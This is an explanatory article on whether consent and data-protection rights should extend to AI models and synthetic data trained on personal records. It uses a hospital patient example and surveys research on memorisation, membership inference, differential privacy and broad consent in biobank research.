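# Should consent and data rights follow personal information into AI models and synthetic data?

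## What are consent, data rights and model-generated derivatives?

Consent is a person's permission for someone else to collect or use information about them. Data rights let the person see that information afterwards, correct it, have it erased, or object to how it is used. Both are easiest to apply to a record, such as a hospital chart with a name at the top, and AI models make them harder to apply. A model trained on a set of records can produce new records, other people can train further models on those, and these models can make predictions about people who were not in the original set. These are all derivatives, a term that covers anything a model produces from personal information and anything that results from training a model on it, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Lawyers, bioethicists and computer scientists disagree about whether the duties owed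 to the people in the original records carry over to derivatives.

### One patient's record, step by step

Suppose a hospital has records of the ages, blood results, diagnoses and treatments of 10,000 patients. It uses them to train a generator, a model that produces artificial patient records resembling the real ones, and sells the artificial records. A company buys them, trains a diagnostic tool on them, and sells the tool to clinics whose patients have never been to the hospital. Two years later, one of the 10,000 patients, who has a rare disease, tells the hospital that she no longer wants her data used.

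Most of this already happens. *Synthetic data mimics real health-care data without patient-privacy concerns* (Strait, 2021) describes how Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis gives its researchers data on simulated patients. These match the real patients in aggregate on measures like blood pressure and kidney function, but none corresponds directly to a real patient. SYNTHEMA (2026), a European project that generates synthetic patients for rare blood diseases, presented four years of work in Padua this November. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a supplier of health record software in Ontario removed identifying details from real patients' records and sold the records to a third party. The province's privacy commissioner criticised the company's lack of transparency but found no evidence of poor anonymisation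 or unlawful use.

While the woman's chart sits in the hospital's own system, her position is ordinary. She is the data subject, the person the information is about. Her chart is personal data, which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's data protection law, and Britain kept a closely aligned version after leaving. She gave the information to get treated, so training a generator on it is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the hospital collected it for. Where a hospital relies on consent for such a use, the GDPR requires that consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" (ISW Legal, *Article 4 — Definitions*). A research hospital may instead ask for broad consent, in which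 a patient agrees to a range of future studies under stated safeguards without knowing what each one will be.

Before training starts, the hospital replaces her name with a code, which makes the record pseudonymised. *Pseudonymisation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the GDPR definition, under which nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without additional information that its holder keeps separate and secure. Because the hospital still has the list of codes, it can identify her, so for the hospital the record is still personal data.

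The next step is to generate the synthetic records. *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?* (Mitchell and Redrup Hill, 2023), a report for the UK medicines regulator, describes three ways to do this. Experts can write rules from known statistics, staff can alter real records by hand, or a machine learning system can learn how the data points relate. The hospital uses machine learning. In one popular design, the generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial records while another compares them with real ones and rejects those it can tell apart. The first network keeps adjusting until its records pass. The woman's chart is one of the 10,000 real records used for comparison. Pilgram and colleagues compared guidance from the UK, Singapore and South Korea and found that regulators in all three treat generating synthetic records this way as processing of personal data, but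 none requires fresh consent in every case. A British hospital could instead rely on a legitimate interest in scientific research.

Synthetic data consists of artificial records generated by a model, in this case one fitted to real records. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* sorts such data by fidelity. A low-fidelity dataset may copy little more than the layout of the original, while a high-fidelity one keeps the relationships between variables, which makes it more useful but also more likely to disclose something. A company building a diagnostic tool wants high fidelity, but the generator can fail a patient with a rare disease in two ways. It may copy her record too closely, giving buyers something close to her chart. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, think this risk is greatest for combinations of attributes that appear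 in the source data but are uncommon in the population. The generator may also leave her out, since synthetic data can lose the original's outliers, as the UK Statistics Authority warns. That protects her privacy, but her disease is then missing from the data, which could harm other people who have it.

The hospital will want to call the synthetic records anonymous for commercial reasons. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 as a draft for consultation, treat data as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a particular synthetic dataset meets that test is a separate technical and legal question.

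The company that buys the records never sees the woman's chart or learns that she exists, and it could not trace her unless someone had carefully logged where each dataset came from. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, make this point about synthetic faces for facial recognition, where original, altered and generated images accumulate in layers. They also borrow a distinction between the data subject, whose information is in the dataset, and the model subject, about whom the trained model makes decisions. The stranger who walks into a clinic with a cough is a model subject, and so is the woman if her own doctor buys the tool.

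When she withdraws her consent, the hospital can easily delete her chart, but the generator, the records it has already sold and the company's tool remain. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) considers three things a person in her position might want: to learn where a model came from and who has received it, to be removed from it, and to stop its future use. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent leaves past processing lawful but bars further processing. Each new prediction is a form of processing, so *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) concludes that withdrawal "requires deconstructing the model". That follows only if the model still encodes her personal data, which might be true of the generator but is much less plausible for the company's diagnostic tool, whose makers never had her record.

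### Three links between a person and a derivative

She could be connected to that tool, or to any other derivative, in three ways. It may retain information about her that someone could learn by examining it. Her data may have helped shape it, which is contribution. Or its use may affect her, regardless of whose data went into it.

Most people who worry about AI and privacy have retention in mind. Models do sometimes memorise individual training examples, and a near-copy of her chart among the synthetic records would be a clear case. That copy might never affect her, because the file could sit unopened on the company's server for ever. Retention also doesn't always depend on her own data. If her sister was also a patient and the sister's chart mentions the family history, the generator could reproduce a fact about her even though the hospital never used her record. A generator may instead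 invent a patient who happens to match a real person outside the training data, and Mitchell and Redrup Hill doubt that data protection law should cover such coincidences.

In principle, we can measure her contribution by removing her record, running everything again, and seeing what changes. The change can be tiny for one statistic that a generator would need to get right and large for another. If her systolic blood pressure is 40 points above the average of the 10,000, removing her lowers that average by only 0.004 points. But if she is one of three patients with her disease, removing her cuts its frequency from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 9,999, a drop of a third, and if she is the only one, the disease disappears from the data. Engineers can cap her contribution with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change a result. But the cap applies to each person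 separately, and all 10,000 patients together still account for nearly everything the generator can do. This makes it hard to measure what contributors deserve by removing them one at a time.

A derivative can also depend heavily on someone's data and reveal very little about them. Whitney and Norman discuss FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 artificial faces that Microsoft built from 511 scans of real people. They describe the scans that go into such faces as low-fidelity representations, far removed from the people scanned.

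Effect can remain when the other two links are gone. Cofone and colleagues illustrate this with Amazon's abandoned algorithm for ranking job applicants, which learned from past CVs to mark women down. Had Amazon trained it on wholly simulated CVs, it would still have had to run real applicants' CVs through it, and those applicants would have faced the same intrusion and possibly the same bias. A correct inference about a group can also harm its members. If a company's synthetic data preserves the habits that go with a particular sexual orientation, the company can use it to guess the orientation of people who gave it nothing. In *Synthetic Health Data*, Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) give the example of a life insurer who raises a customer's rates in the mistaken belief that the customer resembles people with dangerous conditions. The same could happen to the woman in the hospital example,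 whether the model behind the decision came from her hospital or from one in another country.

EU law has something close to two of these links. According to *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, information can "relate" to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Content roughly corresponds to what a derivative retains, and effect to how it affects people. Contribution has no counterpart, so someone whose data helped to make a product, but who is neither visible in it nor affected by it, needs another basis for a claim.

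### Four questions that arguments about consent run together

If the woman complains to the hospital, her complaint could mean several things, and each may need a different answer.

She might mean that she never agreed to this. Whether her original consent covered it depends on purpose as much as on privacy. Pilgram and colleagues compare two uses of records collected for public health research. Under UK rules, making synthetic data so that other researchers can try out their analyses would very likely be compatible with the original purpose, while making it to profile customers for a marketing campaign would count as a new purpose and need its own legal justification. The synthetic records could be equally safe in both cases. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* raises the same concern about patients whose scans are fed into a generator, many of whom may never have explicitly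 agreed to synthetic data generation or to commercial use.

She might accept that she agreed and still want to exercise her rights of access, correction, erasure and objection. These rights do not depend on anyone having done wrong, and some hold even where the hospital never needed her consent. They are hard to apply to a derivative. Mitchell and Redrup Hill ask how the right to correct inaccurate data could apply to a synthetic row when it is unclear whether the row is about anyone, and whom the hospital would have to notify about it.

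A third possibility is that the hospital lied to her, or took the data unlawfully, and she wants a remedy. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has made companies delete deceptively collected data and the models they trained on it. Whitney and Norman list the photo app Everalbum and the weight-loss app Kurbo among the cases. The orders punish deception, so they don't help a patient who consented freely and later changed her mind, although campaigners sometimes cite them as proof that anyone can pull their data out of a model.

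Or she might notice that the hospital is making money. Medical research has long debated whether contributors are owed a share of the benefit. Susser and colleagues observe that synthetic data could weaken the case for paying people, because it puts more distance between them and the product. One could also argue that a hospital with no privacy risk left to manage has less excuse for keeping all the proceeds. Either way, the answer does not depend on the other three. Payment would not make up for missing consent, and she could give full consent and still be paid unfairly.

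In practice, a finding that the data is not about anyone tends to dispose of all four at once. Researchers at Washington University say they do not need ethics board approval for each new study that uses synthetic data, as Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* reports. They still take a training course and sign a data use agreement, according to Strait, so the university has kept some conditions on data that it says nobody can trace to a patient.

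### Where the two sides start

Some people think that duties end once no one is identifiable, because confidentiality exists to protect patients from exposure. On this view, if nobody can find a patient in the synthetic records, nobody can expose her through them, and a right to correct or erase "her" data has nothing to act on. *When Synthetic Data Met Regulation* (2023) argues that output from generators with differential privacy can be anonymous enough to satisfy regulators. Supporters can also point to the drawbacks of extending these duties. Across five studies that Pilgram and colleagues cite, researchers who asked for individual-level data got it between 0% and 58% of the time, and patients with rare diseases have the most to lose when data isn't shared. Bringing anonymised data back under privacy law might also give organisations less reason to anonymise data at all.

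This side can accept that synthetic data can hurt people. Some of the scholars whom Mitchell and Redrup Hill discuss would narrow the definition of personal data and directly regulate harmful uses of algorithms, including those that harm groups. Under that approach, the insurer who misprices the woman's policy would be responsible for the pricing, regardless of any link to her old hospital record.

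Those who think that duties attach to the use of people's data in any form believe that people should have a say over what others do with the data they gave them. The woman may object to helping an insurer, or a company she despises, even if she does not fear exposure, and assuring her that no one will recognise her does not answer that objection. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* applies the ordinary standard of research ethics, that participants should know how others may use their data "even in derived or non-identifiable forms". There is also a legal worry, which Cofone and colleagues raise. De-identifying a record lowers the risk of exposure, but it can also take the data outside most privacy laws, so people may lose legal protection as a result.

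But their argument is about effect, so it protects the stranger at the clinic just as much as the woman whose record went into the generator. The same is true of the complaint in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* that developers fabricate data to represent underserved populations without asking them, since people in those populations may have contributed no data. Showing that the hospital owes something extra to its own 10,000 patients requires a reason based on their contribution, and that reason must have a limit. The doctor who treated the woman also learned from her case, and nobody thinks he needs her permission to use what he learned on his next patient. If the company does need her permission, its use must differ from the doctor's in some relevant way, perhaps because of the sale, the scale, or the fact that she never knew the company was involved.

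## How much of a person's information survives in a model or synthetic dataset?

The doctor who treated the woman with the rare disease learned how the disease responds to treatment, which he can use to help other patients. He may also remember that a teacher from a nearby village had it. Machine learning researchers similarly distinguish generalisation, which is learning patterns that hold across patients, from memorisation, which is retaining specific training examples. What a model or synthetic dataset can reveal about her in particular depends mostly on memorisation, which is hard to measure.

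### Telling memorisation from generalisation

A model's output often doesn't show whether the model memorized it or generalized from its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that answers "What is 2^100?" with all 31 correct digits. The model may have stored the answer from its training data, or it may be able to do the arithmetic.

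Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, resolves such cases by training with the example and then without it. The memorisation score is the change in how often the model gets that example right:

mem(i) = Pr[right on example i, trained with i] − Pr[right on example i, trained without i]

If a model trained on all 10,000 charts predicts the woman's diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, and one trained on the other 9,999 does so 5% of the time, her score is 0.85. Feldman counts anything above a fixed level, such as 0.5, as memorised. Most privacy tests for models are based on the same leave-one-out comparison, and regulators have begun to use it too.

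Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. Their measure is how much shorter a description of the training data becomes once you have the model, minus the saving that a good general model of such data would already give. In symbols this is H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂), where H is uncertainty in bits, X is the training data, Θ stands for the general patterns and Θ̂ is the trained model. To find how much a model can memorise, they trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so anything a model kept had to be memorised. The total rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from a similar test on another family of models, so the figure depends on the design and the training.

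Even the higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, leaves little room for the average person's information. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. A 500-token medical note would get roughly one bit on average, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question about it. But models don't divide their capacity evenly, so some text gets more than the average.

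### Why rare records are most exposed

Morris and colleagues scored training documents by how unusual their words were and found that the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. Their training text was mostly English, and the model reproduced one line of Japanese in full when given a single token.

Feldman explains why models tend to memorise training data. Real data has a long tail, with a few common types and many rare ones, so even a large dataset contains many types that appear exactly once. Suppose a hospital has only one chart for a disease. If the disease affects one patient in 10,000, the next 10,000 patients will probably include another, and a model that memorised the chart will do better on that patient. If it affects one in 100 million, memorising the chart gains almost nothing. One chart isn't enough to tell which situation applies, so an algorithm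 can only get close to the best possible accuracy by memorising both kinds. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 samples from a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples appear only once. An algorithm that doesn't fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Removing memorisation can therefore make a model less accurate, and much of that loss falls on other people with rare conditions.

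### What researchers have extracted from language models

Large language models can reproduce text they were trained on, including personal details. Many people once assumed they didn't, because the models performed almost as well on new text as on training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They selected 1,800 passages that looked copied and checked them with GPT-2's creators. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, some of which appeared in only one document. One passage gave a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. These details were already public, but only as contact information for a software project.

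Later work applies a stricter standard, counting a match as evidence of memorisation only if the model would have been unlikely to produce the same words without training on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave the model the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages outside it. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for about 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the others. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text, and studies that count such short matches overstate memorisation.

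A low average rate can hide extensive memorisation of particular works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet it had memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Over 90% of the first Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least one time in a hundred, given the preceding text. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, the figure was under 0.4%. As a control, the researchers tested books published after the model's training data ended and found no matches apart from boilerplate and popular quotations. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of one author's book, or one patient's chart, a model has memorised.

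Failing to extract information from a model is also weak evidence that the model hasn't retained it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to generate 50-token passages from books. They found that even a probability between one in 10^21 and one in 10^27, depending on the book, was too high to explain by the text being predictable. Nobody could generate enough text to see such a passage come out. Memorisation this faint doesn't matter to someone who only fears exposure, but it does to someone who objects to the retention itself.

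*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a personal detail when given the exact text that preceded it, from associative memorisation, where it does so when asked a question that names the person. Associative memorisation is the bigger worry for a patient, since a snooper is more likely to know her name than the wording of her chart. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied models that had received extra training on a smaller dataset. How often a personal detail appeared in that dataset was a poor predictor of whether the researchers could extract it, although repetition usually makes memorisation more likely. A hospital therefore can't assure a patient that her details are safe just because they occur only once in the training data.

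### Working out who was in the data

Membership inference means working out from a model or dataset whether a given person's record was used to make it. If a haemophilia clinic trains a generator on its own patients' records, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the data can learn the diagnosis without seeing the chart. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

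*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers trained over 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, drawing on up to 100 million examples. Each training set was a random half of a larger pool, so for every example they could compare models that had seen it with models that hadn't. When models went through the data once, as is common for large models, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by model size. Repetition raised the AUC from 0.62 for a model trained once on its data to 0.74 for the same design trained twice on half the data. For a larger model, it reached 0.80 after ten passes.

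A hospital's generator is closer to the repeated case, because its makers have only 10,000 charts and would usually train on them many times. Morris and colleagues predict that simple membership tests will do no better than chance on the average example in today's large language models, which have at least 100 training tokens per parameter. That prediction doesn't cover a patient with a rare disease in a small dataset.

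Hayes and colleagues also found that an attacker can sometimes tell that an example was in a model's training data without being able to extract it. Of the 1,000 examples that their attack flagged most confidently as training data, 713 really were, but the researchers couldn't extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

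### What each step of processing can do

Information theory sets a limit on what each step from chart to diagnostic tool can pass on. The mutual information between two things, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the patients' charts, Y the generator, and Z the synthetic records, made from the generator alone. The data processing inequality is then:

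I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing cannot add information about the source. If the company trains its tool T only on the synthetic records, the same rule gives I(X; T) ≤ I(X; Z), so the tool carries no more information about the charts than the records do. The limit holds only if each step uses nothing but the output of the step before. If the company also trains the tool on purchased insurance claims that mention the woman, the limit no longer applies.

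Processing need not remove information either. Translating every chart into a reversible code changes every character without losing any information. The word "synthetic" therefore doesn't establish that any information about the patients has been removed. That depends on what the particular generator kept. The inequality also doesn't limit what an observer can work out by combining the output with outside knowledge. A neighbour may learn a good deal from a synthetic row that shows an unusual disease in a small town, even if the row means nothing to a stranger.

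### Leakage through synthetic records

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested five kinds of generator by giving an attacker only the synthetic dataset. When the generator had no explicit privacy protection, the attacker could infer with high confidence whether an outlier's record was in the original data. This contradicts the claim, often made by sellers of synthetic data, that artificial rows have no link to real people.

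Many vendors and researchers still rely on a simpler check, which a synthetic dataset passes if its rows are no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) tested this check on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, made from census and bank marketing records with three well-known generators. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and source data, every dataset passed. In the one combination where the researchers ran membership inference against all 1,000 training records, the synthetic data always passed, yet the AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and between 0.6 and 0.8 for another 146. A single result for the whole dataset cannot show that most people were fairly safe while about one in twenty was badly exposed.

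Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When Yao and colleagues trained a generator on data with this person's record, the value appeared in 92% of the resulting synthetic datasets, and when they left the record out, it appeared in none. For an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the person's record was used, finding out for certain would provide one bit of information. Checking a synthetic dataset for this one value provides about 0.79 bits on average. The distance check missed this because one column out of fifteen barely changes the distance between rows.

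These are auditors' attacks, and their assumptions favor the attacker. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 comparison generators on similar data for each person they targeted, which an ordinary buyer would not do. But an observer who knows that only one person in the source data was born in the Netherlands does not need comparison generators.

### Leakage through synthetic text

In text, unusual records can be safer. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on film reviews or news articles, with test records inserted twelve times each, then had it write synthetic versions. An attacker with access to the model could identify the test records with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text reached at most 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. A test record had to appear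 8 to 16 times as often in training to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

The model memorised the most unusual records best, but they left the least trace in the synthetic text because a prompt for an ordinary film review seldom leads the model to reproduce them. One likely reason for the difference from census data is that the generator has to fill in a native country on every row of a table, while a review has no required field like this.

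Synthetic text can leak information about the records a model trained on without copying their sentences. In one test with 50-word records, an average of 29.6 of a record's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that record, against 28.0 when it had not. Runs of eight words almost never appeared in either case. A hospital therefore can't establish that its synthetic notes are safe by checking them for familiar sentences.

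### Models trained on other models

Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Because the student need not see the teacher's training data, people have often proposed it as a way to protect privacy. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that distillation on its own gives only limited privacy. Attackers could infer whose records were in the teacher's training data even when nobody had queried the teacher on those records, because the records had influenced its answers to other queries.

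Later studies have found similar leaks in language models. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that student models reveal which data was in the teacher's private training set, to a degree that varies with the distillation method. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students can pick up memorised data from the teacher's "soft labels", which give a probability for every possible answer instead of a single choice, even when that data was held out of the students' own training. Most of those experiments were small, and it is unclear how far the result extends to deeper models.

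Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied a newer method in which the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions for it. The teacher may have access to confidential records when making those predictions. The trained students revealed which records the teacher had received, and tests that scored the students on fixed reference answers often missed this leak.

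The company's diagnostic tool is also a model trained on another model's output, but these results probably overstate the risk from it. A student model trained on full lists of probabilities gets a much more detailed signal than a tool trained on one sampled table of artificial patients. The tool could still learn a rare value that appeared in the table.

### Limiting what any attacker can learn

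Attacks show only what particular attackers managed. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attacker, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. Let D be the full dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

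and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. This is the leave-one-out comparison again, applied to every possible person and every possible result at once. Engineers usually meet the condition by adding random noise during training.

If ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman was in the data, which is odds of 1 to 99. No result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with her record as without it, so by Bayes' rule the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.72 ÷ 101.72, or about 2.7%. This calculation assumes that her presence tells the observer nothing about who else is in the data.

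| Epsilon | e^ε | A 1% belief can rise to | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its epsilon has told people very little.

Under the post-processing theorem, if M is ε-differentially private, so is anything computed from its output without going back to the data. This holds because a processed result f(M(D)) falls in a given set exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that f sends there, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. If the hospital trains its generator at ε = 1, the synthetic records, the company's tool and every prediction the tool makes keep that guarantee, whatever the company does with them. But if the hospital then trains a second generator on the charts at ε =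 1, the basic guarantee for the pair is only ε = 2, and the 1% belief can rise to 6.9%.

Protection is weaker for groups, with a limit of e^(kε) for k people together, a property called group privacy. For 50 people at ε = 0.1, the limit is e^5, or about 148, so an observer who thought there was a 1% chance that a whole group of 50 took part could raise that estimate to 60%. The same calculation applies to one person with many records. If the hospital stores each visit separately and the guarantee covers a single visit, the limit for a patient with 50 visits is 148 instead of 1.11. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend differentially private training only if it is applied at the right level of record.

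Differential privacy also reduces accuracy, which follows from its definition. If a model trained without the woman's chart has a 1% chance of naming her disease correctly, then at ε = 1 a model trained with it has at most a 2.7% chance. This protects her but makes the model almost useless for the next patient with the disease. Feldman shows that limits on memorisation can reduce accuracy more for less common subgroups. Similarly, Stadler and colleagues found that differential privacy protected the outliers in synthetic data but made the data significantly less useful. They also found that existing software for two popular methods did not meet its formal privacy guarantee and left some records exposed.

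Even with a very small epsilon, an insurer could use group inferences against the woman. Suppose the hospital's synthetic data shows that 60% of people with a certain blood marker develop heart disease. That figure would be almost the same without her chart, so the hospital could publish it and still strongly protect her record.

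## Does consent to research cover training a model?

The woman with the rare disease might still object to an insurer using that heart disease figure. Whether she agreed to that use depends on what the hospital asked her. Suppose that ten years ago she signed a form allowing the hospital to use her records for "future medical research". Nobody mentioned a generator, because the hospital had no plans to build one.

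To get informed consent, researchers normally design a study, explain its purpose, risks and likely benefits, and then ask people to join. With secondary use, the patient's record exists before anyone has thought of the study, so nobody can tell her about it when the record is made. By the time researchers plan the study, she may have moved or died. The hospital can ask her again for each study, ask her once for general consent, or go ahead without asking.

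### Ways of asking

| Type of consent | What the participant agrees to | What the institution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study, which researchers describe to her | Contact everyone again for each new study |
| Tiered | The categories she ticks, such as cancer research but no commercial use | Record each person's choices and filter the data before every use |
| Broad | A range of future research under stated safeguards | Check each new study against that range and keep the safeguards running |
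| Blanket | Any future use, without limits | Almost nothing after she signs |
| Dynamic | Individual studies as they come up, usually through a website or app | Stay in touch with participants for years |
| Meta | How she wants the institution to ask her in future | Offer several of the other types and track who chose which |

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent in *Meta Consent – A Flexible Solution to the Problem of Secondary Use of Health Data* (2016). Under their proposal, a patient could tell the hospital to ask her every time a company wants her genetic data, but give broad consent for university studies that use her ordinary records.

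Specific consent gives her the most control but takes the most work. If 20 studies a year use the hospital's 10,000 charts, the hospital must send 200,000 requests a year. It also loses data whenever someone doesn't reply. If each patient has a 70% chance of saying yes, the chance that all three patients with her disease agree is about 34%.

Tiered and dynamic consent work less well when a study trains a model. A hospital can leave a patient's row in an ordinary database out of each study she objects to, but once it has trained a synthetic data generator on her row, her choice can no longer take full effect. If she ticks "cancer research" but not "commercial use", and the hospital trains a cancer model on her chart and then sells the model, filtering the charts before training does not enforce her second choice.

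### Can someone consent to a system of governance?

In *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?* (2006), Mats Hansson and colleagues gave an influential defence of broad consent to research using biobanks, which store samples and health data. They argued that broad consent is valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies and any change in the biobank's legal or ethical authority. They also argued that prohibiting broad consent would show less respect for autonomy than allowing it, since some people want to give it. On this view, donors make an informed choice because they are told about the system that will decide which studies go ahead.

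Vilhjálmur Árnason, a philosopher who wrote about Iceland's planned national health database in *Coding and Consent* (2004), thought it misleading to describe permission for unforeseen research as informed consent. A donor may understand how an ethics board works without knowing that it will later approve a study she would hate.

Defenders can reply that no consent covers every detail, since a patient who agrees to an operation leaves many decisions to the surgeon. But the surgeon makes those decisions for her benefit, while an ethics board weighs her interests against those of future patients and the institution, so she has more reason to want to know the limits on the board's decisions. Blanket consent sets no limits, while broad consent sets some, provided that the form describes them and the institution keeps to them.

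Institutions do not always keep control of research data. UK Biobank holds data on about half a million volunteers, who gave broad consent to health research. In June, UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) described how someone had removed de-identified participant data from its research platform and listed it for sale on a consumer website, in breach of UK Biobank's agreement with the researchers and their institutions. The breach doesn't invalidate the volunteers' consent, but they shared their data on the understanding that the platform and agreements would protect it.

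### What people say when researchers ask them

In surveys, most people accept broad consent. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, reviewed 30 studies covering more than 33,000 people in *One-time general consent for research on biological samples* (2006). In the studies that asked, 79% to 95% of people were willing to consent once and let an ethics committee choose the research. Wendler concluded that institutions should offer people a simple choice about whether researchers may use their samples.

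That support weakens when people hear about particular studies. In *Moral Concerns and the Willingness to Donate to a Research Biobank*, published in JAMA, Tom Tomlinson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,599 US adults. At first, 68% were willing to donate with blanket consent. The researchers then described seven uses that wouldn't harm donors but might trouble some of them morally. About half were willing to donate when the use was developing safer abortion methods.

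The form of consent seems to have little effect on people's willingness to join a biobank. Saskia Sanderson and colleagues (2017), in *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, randomly assigned 13,000 patients from 11 US health systems to one of three hypothetical biobanks. One offered tiered consent with controlled data sharing, another broad consent with controlled sharing, and the third broad consent with open sharing. About 66% were willing to take part, with no difference between the three. However, 86% wanted to know what would happen if a researcher misused their information.

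These results are consistent with each other if people care more about what researchers do with their data than about how the form is laid out. If so, a form could win more agreement by leaving out the uses people dislike. The surveys are only indirect evidence about AI, since they asked about biobanks and hypothetical choices. Only 15.8% of eligible patients replied to Sanderson's survey, and those who did were probably more favorable to research than those who didn't.

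### The American option that few institutions use

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies fund or conduct. Its revised version, which most institutions have had to follow since January 2019, lets researchers ask for broad consent to store and reuse identifiable information and samples. The form must describe the types of research, the types of institution that might receive the material and how long they may use it. Unless researchers plan to tell participants about each study, the form must also warn them that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. Where relevant, it must say that others may profit from participants' samples and whether participants will get a share.

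Many universities have told their researchers not to use broad consent. The rule makes asking patients riskier for the university than not asking them. If a patient refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive the consent requirement for research on her identifiable records, so the university has to track every refusal across all its departments. If it never asks, it can apply for a waiver, or remove the identifying details so that the consent requirement no longer applies.

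### The European rules on broad consent

The GDPR generally requires consent to be specific. But Recital 33, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the law, allows consent to "certain areas of scientific research" where researchers follow recognised ethical standards. The European Data Protection Board explains what this involves in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in April. The consultation closed on 25 June, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026).

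Under the draft, a consent form must name a field, such as oncology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research, rather than just "scientific research". Before each project, the institution must check that the work falls within that field and within what participants would reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the institution should ask them for new consent to that project. It should also publish details of its projects and consider safeguards such as an independent oversight body or a time limit on the consent.

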